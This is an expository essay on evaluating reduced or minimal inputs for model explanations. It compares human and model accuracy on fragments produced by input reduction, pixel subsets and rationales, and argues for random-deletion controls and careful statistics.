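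The results show how badly this can go. OpenAI's o3-mini classified sentiment with an accuracy of 0.957 on full texts. Raiyan and colleagues then gave it half of the tokens, ranked by one of two attribution methods:

| Tokens kept | GlobEnc | DecompX |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored half | 0.932 | 0.641 |
| Random half | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| Lowest-scored half | 0.626 | 0.696 |

With GlobEnc, the ranking works as intended. With DecompX, the half of the words ranked most important was less useful to o3-mini than a random half, or even the half ranked least important. If crowd workers had failed on those top-ranked words, that would not have shown that o3-mini relies on words people don't understand, because o3-mini had trouble with them too.

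A model trained to select its own rationale, such as Shen and colleagues' LimitedInk, predicts the label from the selected words alone, so it has no such gap between the words and the answer. Its preset rationale length also makes texts easy to compare. But the selected words explain only LimitedInk's own answers, not those of an existing classifier that reads the whole text.

| Procedure | When it scores the units | Does it check the answer? | What sets the length |
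|---|---|---|---|
| Input reduction | After every deletion | Yes, the label must stay the same | The point where the label would change |
| Sufficient input subset | After every masked pixel or block | Yes, confidence must reach τ | The threshold |
| Delta debugging | Never | Yes, the output must stay the same | The point where no single unit can go |
| Top k percent | Once | No | The researcher |
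| Trained selector | As part of the model | The answer comes only from the selected words | The researcher |

### Choices that change what people see

**Deletion or masking.** Deleting "Broncos" leaves "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?", which looks garbled but complete. Replacing the word with a dot would show readers that something is missing between "the" and "practice". Workers should see the gaps only if the model also received them, because otherwise they have information that the model lacked.

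In the last step of the Broncos path, the model's confidence falls from about 0.9 to 0.5 or lower. Input reduction's stopping rule allows this because the answer is unchanged. A confidence threshold τ of 0.8 would have kept "Where did practice Super?", which is no clearer to a reader. In other cases, a threshold may keep a word that people need. When the algorithm restores pixels or words in a fixed order, raising τ never shortens the result.

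Feng and colleagues set no minimum length and often ended up with one word. For its human test, the overinterpretation study kept the last 5%, 30% or 50% of pixels to survive backward selection, rather than showing people the sufficient input subsets themselves. This keeps the amount of visible material the same across images and shows how human accuracy changes with that amount. But a fixed 5% may not reach the confidence threshold on every image, so these versions are less closely tied to the model's answer. On average, though, the classifiers were slightly more confident on the 5% versions than on the full images.

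For tasks with paired inputs, Feng and colleagues shortened the question or hypothesis and left the passage, picture or premise whole. They chose these tasks because a person obviously needs more than a word or two of the question, and they report similar results for sentiment analysis and quiz questions, which have only one text. Leaving one part whole lets workers guess from it. If a passage contains only one place name, a reader who sees "Where" will probably find the answer, and might find it without any question. Showing another group the passage but no question would measure how much of the score comes from such guessing.

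Feng and colleagues sampled only examples the model answered correctly. The overinterpretation study also required a confidence of at least 0.99. Both rules simplify scoring, but they may also leave out some of the hardest fragments, since the sufficient input subsets of misclassified CIFAR-10 images were consistently smaller than those of correctly classified ones. This is surprising because the classifiers were less confident on their mistakes and so would normally need more pixels to reach the threshold. Rabin and colleagues sampled both correct and incorrect predictions.

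### Prompts for language models

Commercial language models often return only text and don't provide gradients, so delta debugging suits them better than input reduction. But their output isn't limited to a short list of labels, so a researcher has to define what counts as the same answer.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* reduces a prompt for a task with a strict format. The model turns programming requests into logical formulas, guided by a worked example in the prompt. Delta debugging shortens the example and tests each version on two requests. It accepts a version only if the model reproduces the original formulas for both requests in two separate runs. The second run guards against versions that succeed by luck, since a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt.

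Six models, each run at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is, removed 65.3% of characters on average. Removal ranged from 38.4% to 87.3% across the 12 runs. Every run started from the same 1,749-character worked example, so the average is weak evidence about prompts in general. The models have 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers caution that the findings may not carry over to proprietary frontier models. Descriptions of how one request related to the previous one lost 72.6% of their characters on average, while identifiers such as "P1" lost 42.6%, so someone reading the reduced text would see mostly labels and symbols.

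A shortened prompt may also work only for the model that produced it. The researchers gave each shortened example to the five other models at temperature 0, for a total of 30 pairings. The output had a usable format in 22 of these, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. The example shortened with Qwen-2.5-32B worked for none of the other models.

Earlier models varied just as much in this respect. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced hypotheses to a second entailment model, it made the same prediction for 81.3% of them. In the overinterpretation study, one classifier was 94.8% accurate on its own 5% pixel subsets, but three others were only 25.8% to 29.2% accurate on those same subsets. To test a new model on people, researchers therefore need to produce new fragments with that model.

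In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models write shorter versions of prompts instead of deleting parts of them. The 60 prompts averaged 128 words, and the best method with Llama-3.1-8B cut them to about 4% of their original length. A rewritten prompt can contain words that weren't in the original, so it isn't a reduced input and doesn't show which of the original words mattered.

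It is also unclear how well the rewritten prompts preserved the output. Juston and colleagues compared the new outputs with the old using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and report an average of 0.89. But Raiyan and colleagues' results suggest that BERTScore barely falls even when the damage is severe. When GPT-3.5 summarised texts from the lowest-scored half of their tokens, the BERTScore against reference summaries fell only from 0.889 to 0.850, while a simple measure of shared words fell from 0.282 to 0.084.

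None of these prompt studies tested the shortened versions on human readers in its main evaluation. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* tested them only on models, and Raiyan and colleagues relied on automatic scores. So did Adeyemi and colleagues, who measured accuracy, cost and agreement with the model's unshortened output. Juston and colleagues name human preference studies as a next step.

Such a test is feasible with a current model if the task has a fixed set of answers, such as deciding whether a review is positive. The researcher could use delta debugging to shorten the review, leave the instructions intact, and run the model again to confirm each accepted cut. Crowd workers would then read ordinary words rather than logical notation, and the researcher could score their answers as in the older studies.

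## Comparing accuracy on original and reduced inputs

Feng and colleagues found that people were less accurate on reduced inputs from their three 2017 models than on the originals, but the size of the drop varied greatly across the three tasks. For each task, one group of crowd workers answered from 200 original inputs and another group from the reduced versions. The model's accuracy on these examples is 100% in both conditions because the researchers used only examples it had answered correctly.

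| Task | Original | Reduced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 48.86 |
| Textual entailment: premise implies hypothesis | 76.40 | 27.66 | 48.74 |
| Textual entailment: neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 2.74 |
| Textual entailment: contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 15.60 |
| Questions about a picture | 76.11 | 40.60 | 35.51 |

All the scores are percentages of correct answers except those for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages. A SQuAD answer can be partly right, so its score is an F1, which compares the words in the worker's answer with those in the gold answer. If the gold answer is "Colorado Springs experiments", a worker who wrote "Colorado Springs" would have a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8.

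People also made many mistakes on the original inputs. On neutral pairs, where the premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis, they matched the gold label only slightly more than half the time. Their accuracy on the reduced inputs should therefore be compared with their accuracy on the original inputs, not with the model's 100%.

### Chance level and the share of accuracy kept

The size of a drop also depends on how far a score can fall. Chance level is the accuracy that guessing would reach, and in textual entailment, with three labels, it is 33.3%. A fall from 76% to 33% would mean that people had lost everything the text told them, even though they still got a third of the answers right. To allow for this, a researcher can calculate how much of people's above-chance accuracy survives the reduction:

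share kept = (reduced − chance) / (original − chance)

A value of 1 means that people are as accurate on the reduced inputs as on the originals. At 0, they do no better than guessing on the reduced inputs, and below 0 they do worse.

The formula gives strange results when applied to each of the three entailment classes separately: −13% for entailment, 88% for neutral and 64% for contradiction. This happens because people don't guess the classes equally often. A worker who always answers "neutral" gets 100% on the neutral pairs and 0% on the others without reading any of them.

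Averaging accuracy across the three classes with equal weight solves this problem. Suppose someone ignores the text and answers "entailment" 20% of the time, "neutral" 50% and "contradiction" 30%. Their expected accuracies on the three classes are those same percentages, which average 33.3%. Any other guessing habit gives the same average, because the three percentages always add up to 100.

People's average accuracy over the three classes fell from 69.3% on the original inputs to 47.0% on the reduced ones. Chance is 33.3%, so people kept (47.0 − 33.3) / (69.3 − 33.3) = 0.38 of their above-chance accuracy and lost a little over 60%.

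In the other two tasks, people type their own answers, so there is no list of labels from which to calculate chance level. Measuring it requires another group who see the passage or picture without any question. Feng and colleagues report no such group, but their scores still set an upper limit on the share of their score that people kept. If guessing never succeeded, that share would be 31.72 / 80.58 = 39% on the passage questions and 53% on the picture questions. Any success from guessing lowers these shares. For example, if people without a question scored 20 on the passages, the share kept would be only 19%.

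People kept 38% of their above-chance accuracy in entailment and at most 39% in reading comprehension. The raw drops alone make the reduction look more than twice as harmful to reading comprehension, because accuracy fell by 49 points on the passage questions and by an average of 22 points in entailment.

### Why the neutral class hardly moves

Feng and colleagues don't explain why accuracy on neutral pairs fell by less than three points. One likely reason is that "neutral" is a sensible answer when a fragment doesn't say enough to be implied or contradicted. A careful reader may therefore choose it, which counts as correct on a neutral pair.

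A simple model shows how this could produce the scores. Suppose that workers know the answer to a share k of the pairs in every class and guess the rest, choosing label c with probability g_c. Then

accuracy on class c = k + (1 − k) · g_c

The three guessing probabilities add up to 1, so the three accuracies add up to 1 + 2k. This is enough to solve for k and then for each g_c.

| | Original | Reduced |
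|---|---|---|
| Pairs to which workers know the answer | 54% | 20% |
| Guesses that are "entailment" | 49% | 9% |
| Guesses that are "neutral" | 3% | 40% |
| Guesses that are "contradiction" | 48% | 50% |

Under this model, workers knew far fewer answers when they saw the fragments but guessed "neutral" much more often. On neutral pairs, the two changes nearly cancel out. The ratio of the two values of k is 0.38, the same as the share kept, so the share kept here means that for every 100 full pairs workers understood, they understood 38 reduced ones.

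The model is too simple to take literally, because workers' guesses must depend partly on the text. Some fragments probably suggest one label strongly, as "sleeping" would beside a premise about people dancing. The calculation also implies that uninformed workers choose "contradiction" even more often than "neutral", so defaulting to "neutral" can't be the full explanation. Workers' reluctance to say that a premise implies a one-word fragment may matter just as much.

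Researchers can check this by recording which wrong label people choose. If people choose "neutral" when they are unsure, it should account for most of the errors on the other two classes. Feng and colleagues published only the share of correct answers.

### How precise the scores are

A score based on a limited number of answers would come out somewhat differently if the researchers repeated the test. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a proportion p based on n independent answers, it is

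SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of repetitions, the score will fall within two standard errors of the true value. For the difference between two separate groups, the standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Feng and colleagues don't say how many answers each score is based on. If the 200 entailment pairs were spread evenly over the three classes and each got one answer per condition, each score would be based on about 67 answers. The drop of 2.7 points on the neutral class would then have a standard error of about 8.6 points, so it could easily be noise. The drop of 48.7 points on the entailment class would be more than six times its standard error, which is too large to be noise. The drop of 15.6 points on the contradiction class would be borderline, with a standard error of 7.9 points.

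The share kept is less certain than the scores used to calculate it, because it is one uncertain difference divided by another. On the same assumption, its standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

Collecting several answers per example helps, but less than the formula suggests. If five workers read the same meaningless fragment, they will probably all fail, so their answers are not independent. The effective n lies between the number of examples and the number of answers. For a score near 50%, a standard error of 3 points requires about 280 independent answers, which is more than the whole entailment sample. The formula also doesn't apply to F1, because an answer can earn partial credit. The standard error for F1 is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by √n.

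### Scores after further training

Feng and colleagues repeated the human test after training their models to be less confident on reduced inputs. The training barely changed the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs, but input reduction now left longer fragments.

| Task | Human score before | Human score after | Words left before | Words left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1) | 31.72 | 51.61 | 2.27 | 4.97 |
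| Entailment, average of three classes | 47.0 | 48.9 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| Questions about a picture | 40.60 | 51.85 | 2.30 | 2.87 |

The 20-point gain on the passage questions is substantial. In entailment, the share kept rose only from 38% to 43%, well within the margin of error estimated above, and accuracy on the neutral class fell from 52.66% to 50.50%.

These gains may also have come simply from people having more to read, since the reduced passage questions more than doubled in length. The scores alone don't show whether the added length or a better choice of words made the difference.

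### Pictures with most of their pixels missing

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* applies the same comparison to images. The researchers took 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that their classifiers had labelled correctly and confidently, ten from each of the ten classes, and prepared the 5%, 30% and 50% versions described earlier. Four volunteers, rather than paid crowd workers, assigned each of these 300 pictures to one of the ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

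| Pixels kept | Human accuracy | Standard deviation | Share kept, taking 94% for full images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% | 4.8 | 11% |
| 30% | 40.0% | 2.5 | 36% |
| 50% | 68.2% | 3.6 | 69% |

On the whole CIFAR-10 test set, the classifiers were 92% to 95% accurate when given 5% of each image's pixels, about the same as with full images. People given 5% of the pixels were only 19.2% accurate, about what someone would score by narrowing the ten classes down to five and then guessing. The researchers suspect that colour helped people, since a patch of blue sky suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

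The 19.2% score comes from only four participants. Treating their 400 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.0 points. But all four people saw the same 100 pictures, and counting only those pictures gives a standard error of 3.9 points. Even with the larger standard error, the score is more than two standard errors above the 10% expected by chance.

The other figures are less certain because the volunteers never classified the full images. The 94% comes from a 2011 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, who had labelled CIFAR-10 images by hand. His images were not limited to ones that a classifier found easy, so people might have scored higher on the 100 images used here. If they had scored 98%, the share of accuracy kept at 5% would be 10% instead of 11%, so the result for the smallest versions would barely change.

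The order of presentation is a more serious problem for the larger versions. Every volunteer saw all 100 pictures at 5%, then at 30%, then at 50%. By the last round, they had seen parts of each picture twice and had practised on 200 items. The scores of 40.0% and 68.2% may therefore be higher than newcomers would have achieved. Giving each size to a different group, or showing each person each picture at only one size, would have avoided this.

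The volunteers also didn't see pictures reduced to randomly chosen pixels, so we can't tell from their scores whether the choice of pixels helped or hurt them.

### Shrinking images until people fail

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) worked in the opposite order, first removing as much of an image as people could do without and then testing computer models on what remained. They cropped a natural image or lowered its resolution step by step until more than half of the participants failed to identify the object. The last version that people could still recognise is called a minimal image.

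Accuracy fell steeply when the smallest recognisable crop was made slightly smaller. Ullman and colleagues measured this drop with the recognition gap, which is described in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020). The gap is the share of people who recognise the smallest recognisable crop minus the share who recognise the largest unrecognisable one. If 90% recognise the first and 20% recognise the second, the gap is 0.7.

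On crops chosen this way, the average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the machine vision algorithms of the time. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that those algorithms lacked.

That conclusion depends on how the researchers chose the crops. They searched for the exact point at which people stop recognising an object, so the human gap is positive by definition. A model may have a similar point elsewhere in the same image, but a search guided by people's answers would find it only by chance. When Funke and colleagues adapted the experiment to test people and machines under more similar conditions, they no longer found the difference.

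The same objection applies to reduced inputs, with the roles swapped. Input reduction keeps only fragments on which the model gives its original answer, so the model's perfect score on them is a result of the selection. People's answers play no part in the selection, so their score can fall. Some of the gap between the model's 100% and people's 47% would appear even if both read text in much the same way but relied on different words.

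A fairer comparison is between people and a second model that also took no part in the selection. The transfer tests described earlier used such models, and their results differed for text and images. The second entailment model agreed with the first on 81.3% of the reduced hypotheses, while people chose the right label for 47.0%. The text fragments therefore contained something that another model could use but people mostly couldn't.

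The three image classifiers that saw 5% pixel subsets selected by another classifier were right at most 29.2% of the time, not far above the volunteers' 19.2%. One of the three had the same design as the classifier that selected the pixels. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the classifiers labelled the whole test set and the volunteers saw only 100 pictures. Still, much of the gap between people and the original classifier seems to arise because that classifier selected the pixels, rather than from a general difference between people and machines.

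### Pictures behind coloured bars

Researchers can also treat people and models alike by hiding parts of a picture according to a rule that depends on neither. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew evenly spaced horizontal bars across 80 photographs of objects from 80 classes. The bars were black or matched a colour from the object or its surroundings. Their occlusion factor of 0.5 suggests that the bars hid about half of the area they crossed.

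The study recruited 240 people through Prolific and kept the data of 165. Each trial showed a photograph, with or without bars over it, and then an uncovered photograph, each for 150 milliseconds. Participants had up to three seconds to say whether the two objects belonged to the same class, a task on which guessing would be right half the time. Objects from different classes were of related kinds and similar in size and appearance.

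| First picture | Accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 93.0% | |
| Black bars | 87.4% | 87% |
| Bars in an object colour | 87.1% | 86% |
| Bars in a scene colour | 85.5% | 82% |

All three kinds of bar lowered accuracy significantly, but people coped well with them. Scene-coloured bars lowered accuracy slightly more than black ones, while the difference between black and object-coloured bars was not significant. People took about 30 milliseconds longer to answer with bars than without.

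This design avoids the repetition problem in the CIFAR-10 test. Each set of trials contained 80 different photographs, 20 in each of the four conditions, so no one judged a barred version of a photograph they had already seen without bars. The conditions rotated across sets so that every photograph appeared in all four.

The exclusion rule probably makes people look somewhat more accurate than they are. King and colleagues rejected participants who got less than 75% right, either on the attention checks or in the experiment overall. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have paid attention and found the barred pictures hard. Removing them raises average accuracy, most of all in the difficult conditions.

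Minimal images may explain why bars do so little damage. According to *What takes the brain so long* (2020), an object usually contains several minimal images, each of which people can recognise on its own. If a bar hides one, another may still be visible. The same study found that recognising a minimal image takes hundreds to thousands of milliseconds, much longer than recognising a complete object. A 150-millisecond display is therefore too short for a fair test of heavily reduced pictures, although it was long enough for these photographs.

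People kept 82% to 87% of their above-chance accuracy when they viewed pictures through the bars, compared with 69% when they saw half of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. But the CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, their remaining pixels can be scattered, and the volunteers had to name the object instead of matching it to a second picture. Any of these differences could account for the gap, so it doesn't show that the pixels a classifier needs are less useful to people than those visible between evenly spaced bars.

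## Adding a random-deletion control

People do worse when they see less of an input, whichever part they see. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, human accuracy rose with the share of pixels left visible (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers suggest that larger subsets contain more meaningful content. But accuracy would probably rise in much the same way with randomly chosen pixels, so the correlation is weak evidence about the classifier's choice of pixels.

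The same doubt applies to reduced text. On Feng and colleagues' passage questions, people's F1 fell from 80.58 to 31.72, but any version of the question with two or three words left might have done as much damage. With A again standing for accuracy, a random-deletion control splits the drop into the cost of having so little to read and the extra cost of the particular words that the reduction kept:

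A(original) − A(reduced) = [A(original) − A(random)] + [A(random) − A(reduced)]

A(random) − A(reduced) is negative if the words kept in the reduced questions help people more than randomly kept words do. If people had scored 35 on random versions of the passage questions, shortness would explain 45.6 points of the 48.9-point drop, and the choice of words only 3.3. If they had scored 20, the reduced questions would be better than random ones by 11.7 points, even though people still lost most of their accuracy on the reduced questions.

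A random-deletion control serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) applied the idea to explanations written in prose, with the language models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o as judges instead of people. The judges were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo. With at most 240 answers per condition, none of these differences is distinguishable from noise.

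### Building the random versions

Each random version should come from the same item as the reduced version it is compared with, because some items are much harder than others. Feng and colleagues, for example, compared a question reduced to two words with two random words from the same question.

The random version should also break the text into the same number of pieces. Three neighbouring words can form a phrase, while three scattered words usually can't. Suppose the original has n words and the reduced version keeps k of them in m unbroken stretches. A researcher can draw a matching random version in three steps:

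1. Lay out k words in a row and cut the row at m − 1 randomly chosen places out of the k − 1 available. This gives the lengths of the m stretches.
2. Lay out the n − k deleted words, which have n − k + 1 gaps before, between and after them.
3. Put the stretches, in order, into m randomly chosen gaps, with no more than one in each gap.

There are C(k − 1, m − 1) × C(n − k + 1, m) possible versions, all equally likely, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

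Feng and colleagues' nine-word question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" shrank to "did practice Super", three words in three separate stretches. The formula gives 1 × 35 = 35 random versions of the same shape. Eleven of them contain "Broncos", the word a reader needs most. Someone who sees "Where Broncos Super" can probably find the answer in the passage, but someone who sees "the for Bowl" cannot.

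Workers' responses to a single random version of an item depend partly on which words happened to be deleted. This variation mostly averages out over 200 items, but it makes the result for any one item hard to interpret. If five workers answer each item, the researcher can show each a different random version at no extra cost. Feng and colleagues made one random version per original.

Discarding random versions that change the model's answer would defeat the purpose of the control, because the remaining versions would themselves be reduced inputs. The model's answers on all random versions are still worth recording. If the answer stays the same on most of them, the reduction hardly had to select anything, and people should do about equally well on reduced and random versions. This can easily happen with mild cuts, as o3-mini's high accuracy on random halves of texts suggests.

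The random version also has to be displayed the same way as the reduced version, so if dots mark the gaps in one, they should mark them in the other. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) left the whole text visible and highlighted the important words, so the appropriate baseline was the same text with random words highlighted.

For images, the counterpart of an unbroken stretch is a connected patch of pixels. When the remaining pixels form a strip along the bottom edge, as happened with one CIFAR-10 classifier, scattered random pixels are a poor control because they might show people parts of the object that no strip along an edge could. A strip of the same size elsewhere in the picture would be a fairer comparison.

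### How much unbroken text helps

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, provide the best evidence that the number of pieces matters. Their system, FRESH, uses one model to score the words of a text, keeps only a high-scoring part of each text, and trains a second model on those parts alone. Mechanical Turk workers then took the second model's place. They judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether proposed answers to questions about passages from the MultiRC dataset were true or false.

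Workers saw about 30% of each review or 20% of each passage, either as an unbroken stretch or as separately chosen words. Each task had 100 items. Three workers judged each version, and Jain and colleagues scored the majority answer.

| Text shown | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| FRESH, unbroken | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Random, unbroken | 0.84 | 0.65 |
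| FRESH, scattered | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Random, scattered | 0.65 | 0.58 |

On film reviews, keeping the random words together raised accuracy by 19 points. FRESH's choice of words added 8 points for unbroken text and 22 for scattered text. The wrong control would have distorted both results. FRESH's unbroken text would seem to have a 27-point advantage over random scattered words, and its scattered words would seem only 3 points better than a random unbroken stretch.

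With 100 items, the 22-point gap is nearly four times its standard error, and the 8-point gap is a little under twice. The gaps of 4 and 7 points on MultiRC are at most about one standard error, so it's unclear whether FRESH's choice of words helped people there. These estimates treat the conditions as separate samples, but all of them used the same items, so an item-by-item comparison could be more precise.

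Workers also rated how easy each text was to read, from 1 to 5. A random stretch of a film review scored 3.80, and the stretch FRESH selected scored 3.88. A high readability score for a rationale therefore means little without a score for comparable random text.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had the same problem with abstracts of scientific papers, which people had to assign to computer science, mathematics or physics. On their scale from −1 to 1, three random words scored 0.07 and three random phrases of two to four words scored 0.29. Two explanation methods that picked single words scored 0.26, slightly below the random phrases. The phrases had an advantage because they kept neighboring words together and contained more words, so methods that pick single words need to be compared with random single words.

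### Whether to match the kind of word

Random deletion keeps content words (such as nouns and main verbs) and function words in roughly their original proportions, but input reduction may not. In Feng and colleagues' published examples, questions about a passage shrank to fragments such as "the based", "is the risk the" and "Who the defeat the". Entailment hypotheses were more often reduced to content words, such as "blue", "sleeping" and "dog", though one became "are".

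People will do worse on a reduction that keeps mostly function words than on random words, because words like "the" and "is" carry little information by themselves. They may do better on one that keeps mostly content words, which carry more. A researcher could remove this effect by drawing random versions with the same number of content and function words as the reduced version.

If the question is whether the words that preserved the model's answer are useful to people, the random version should not match the reduced input's word types. A model that can give the same answer from words like "the" and "is" differs from people in the way the test is meant to detect, and matching would hide that difference. A matched version is useful as an additional condition because it helps explain the result. If people score 40 on ordinary random versions, 25 on matched ones and 10 on the reduced inputs,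 half of the 30-point shortfall comes from the kind of words the reduction kept, and half from the particular words.

Matching can also leave very few possible controls. The Tesla question shrank to "did", and its only other function words are "What" and "on". A matched control would have to be one of these three words, and "did" is the reduced input itself.

Feng and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues all chose their random words without regard to word type. Feng and colleagues don't report how often their fragments consisted of function words, although anyone with the fragments could count them. Nguyen mentions an earlier study of questions about pictures, in which researchers informally judged explanations by parts of speech, assuming that nouns are important. That assumption is risky when people have to answer from the words, because a reader who sees the function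 word "where" knows to look for a place.

### Which version people prefer

Feng and colleagues showed workers the original input with two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one cut to the same length at random, and asked which shortened version they preferred. They didn't ask anyone to answer from the random versions.

Workers chose the reduced version 53.70% of the time for questions about passages and 61.60% for questions about pictures. In textual entailment, they chose it 42.31% of the time when the premise implied the hypothesis, 50.64% for neutral pairs and 49.87% for contradictions. Feng and colleagues describe these choices as "almost fifty-fifty" and conclude that the reduced inputs look almost random to people.

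That description doesn't fit the picture questions. If people had no preference, a share based on 200 independent votes would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 61.60% share is 3.3 standard errors above 50%. A result that far from 50% in either direction would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests, so it is still convincing even though it is the most extreme of five figures.

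The number of votes is unknown. It can't have been 200, because each vote would then be worth half a percentage point and 61.60% would be impossible. Even with 125 votes, the smallest number that could produce this figure, 61.60% is 2.6 standard errors above 50%. People therefore had a modest but real preference for the reduced picture questions. This fits the earlier impression that "flower?" is easier to interpret than "did".

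The other four figures are consistent with no preference. The figure for the passage questions is about one standard error above 50%. If each entailment class had about 67 votes, the lowest figure, 42.31%, is 1.3 standard errors below 50%.

No clear preference is still weak evidence that the two versions are equally useful. Suppose a worker prefers whichever version would let them answer, and picks at random if both would or neither would. If a is the share of reduced versions that work and b is the share of random versions that work, then

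share choosing the reduced version = ½ + (a − b)/2

A difference in accuracy thus moves the preference rate away from 50% by only half as much. On this assumption, 61.60% corresponds to an accuracy advantage of 23 points for the reduced picture questions. The 53.70% for passage questions corresponds to 7 points, but the margin of error also doubles, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −7 to +22 points.

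Workers could see the original, so they may have picked the version that looked more like it, or they may have picked the one that sounded more grammatical. An even split could also result from strong preferences that cancel out, with workers clearly favoring the reduced version on half the items and clearly rejecting it on the rest. Publishing the votes for each item would show whether this happened.

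Feng and colleagues therefore controlled for length when measuring people's preferences but not when measuring their accuracy. They did not measure A(random), so we cannot tell how much of the 49-point drop on passage questions came from shortness alone.

### Preferences after further training

Feng and colleagues repeated both human tests after training their models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. They first reduced every training example and collected all the shortest versions that the beam search found. They then trained each model further to maximise

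Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum runs over ordinary examples x and rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct label y. The second sum runs over the reduced examples x̃ and rewards high entropy H, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels. With three labels, the entropy is about 0.11 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and reaches its maximum of about 1.10 when each label has a probability of one third. The weight λ was 0.001 for the passage and entailment models and 0.0001 for the picture model.

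| Task | Human score before | Human score after | Chose reduced version before | Chose reduced version after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1) | 31.72 | 51.61 | 53.70% | 62.75% |
| Entailment: premise implies hypothesis | 27.66 | 32.37 | 42.31% | 50.62% |
| Entailment: neutral | 52.66 | 50.50 | 50.64% | 58.94% |
| Entailment: contradiction | 60.60 | 63.90 | 49.87% | 56.92% |
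| Questions about a picture | 40.60 | 51.85 | 61.60% | 61.88% |

Feng and colleagues cut new random versions to match the new fragment lengths, so the preference test still compares texts of equal length. The higher human scores could be due to the longer fragments, which now averaged about five words for passage questions, so the argument for better word choice depends on the preference test.

The evidence is strongest on passage questions. Assuming 200 votes again, the 62.75% preference for the new fragments over random ones is 3.6 standard errors above 50%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase from 53.70% is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors.

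The results for the other two tasks are weaker. The preference for reduced examples averages 55.5% over the three entailment classes, only about 1.6 standard errors above an even split, although Feng and colleagues write that people now prefer them. Where the premise implies the hypothesis, the preference rose to only 50.62%, which is no preference. Accuracy on neutral pairs fell slightly.

On picture questions, accuracy rose by 11 points while the preference barely changed, as one would expect if people benefited from the extra words rather than from a better choice of words. The fragments grew by only about half a word, but that can matter in a question this short. One went from "flower?" to "What color is flower?"

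Length can still affect the preference test indirectly. When both versions have only one or two words, both are often useless and workers have to pick at random, which pulls the result towards 50%. With five words, the two versions are more likely to differ noticeably. To test this, researchers could stop the original model's reduction at five words and compare the result with five random words. If people still preferred the reduced version about 63% of the time, the further training would not explain the preference.

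Feng and colleagues also used random deletion as a control for their training method. They trained models to be uncertain about randomly shortened inputs of the same length as the reduced ones. This didn't improve the models' accuracy on ordinary examples or lengthen the fragments that input reduction left. The benefit therefore seems to depend on training with inputs that the model is wrongly confident about. However, they judged these fragments only by length and didn't test them on human readers.

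### Answering from random text

Shen and colleagues asked workers to guess the sentiment of 100 correctly classified film reviews from either LimitedInk's rationales or random words. They tested both at five lengths, and no worker saw the same review twice.

The random versions contained as many words as the rationales, but Shen and colleagues set the number of stretches to LimitedInk's average for each length rather than matching each rationale. When a rationale was one long passage, its random counterpart could therefore be in several pieces, and Jain and colleagues' results suggest that this would make the rationale look better than it should. The bias would be reversed when a rationale was more fragmented than average.

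With 10% of the words, people were right 61% of the time from the rationales and 63% from random text. For the longer versions, Shen and colleagues report people's accuracy separately for positive and negative reviews. The table below averages the two figures, so guessing would score 50%.

| Words shown | Rationale | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (accuracy) | 61% | 63% | −2 |
| 20% | 69% | 67% | +2 |
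| 30% | 77% | 69.5% | +7.5 |
| 40% | 80.5% | 71% | +9.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 73.5% | +7.5 |

Shen and colleagues cite the 10% result as evidence that the shortest rationales are not the best for human understanding. These rationales are worse than longer ones, but the figures don't show that they are worse than random text. Workers completed 1,169 sets of five reviews, which gives about 585 answers for each combination of length and method. The 2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a repeat of the study could easily reverse it.

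The data support the more cautious claim that the shortest rationales gave people no detectable help beyond that of random text. If all the answers are independent, the data are compatible with an advantage of up to about 4 points, but the true limit is higher because many workers judged the same 100 reviews.

Shen and colleagues also report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02), but they tested whether the two groups chose "negative" at the same rate, not whether they were equally accurate. They coded "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 2 and compared the average codes, which were 1.24 for the rationales and 1.32 for random text. Two groups can be equally accurate but choose "negative" at different rates, or choose it at the same rate but differ greatly in accuracy.

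The reported standard deviations, 0.71 and 0.54, are also impossible for answers coded only as 1 and 2. The standard deviation of such answers is at most 0.5, which occurs when they are evenly split. With an average of 1.24, it would be 0.43.

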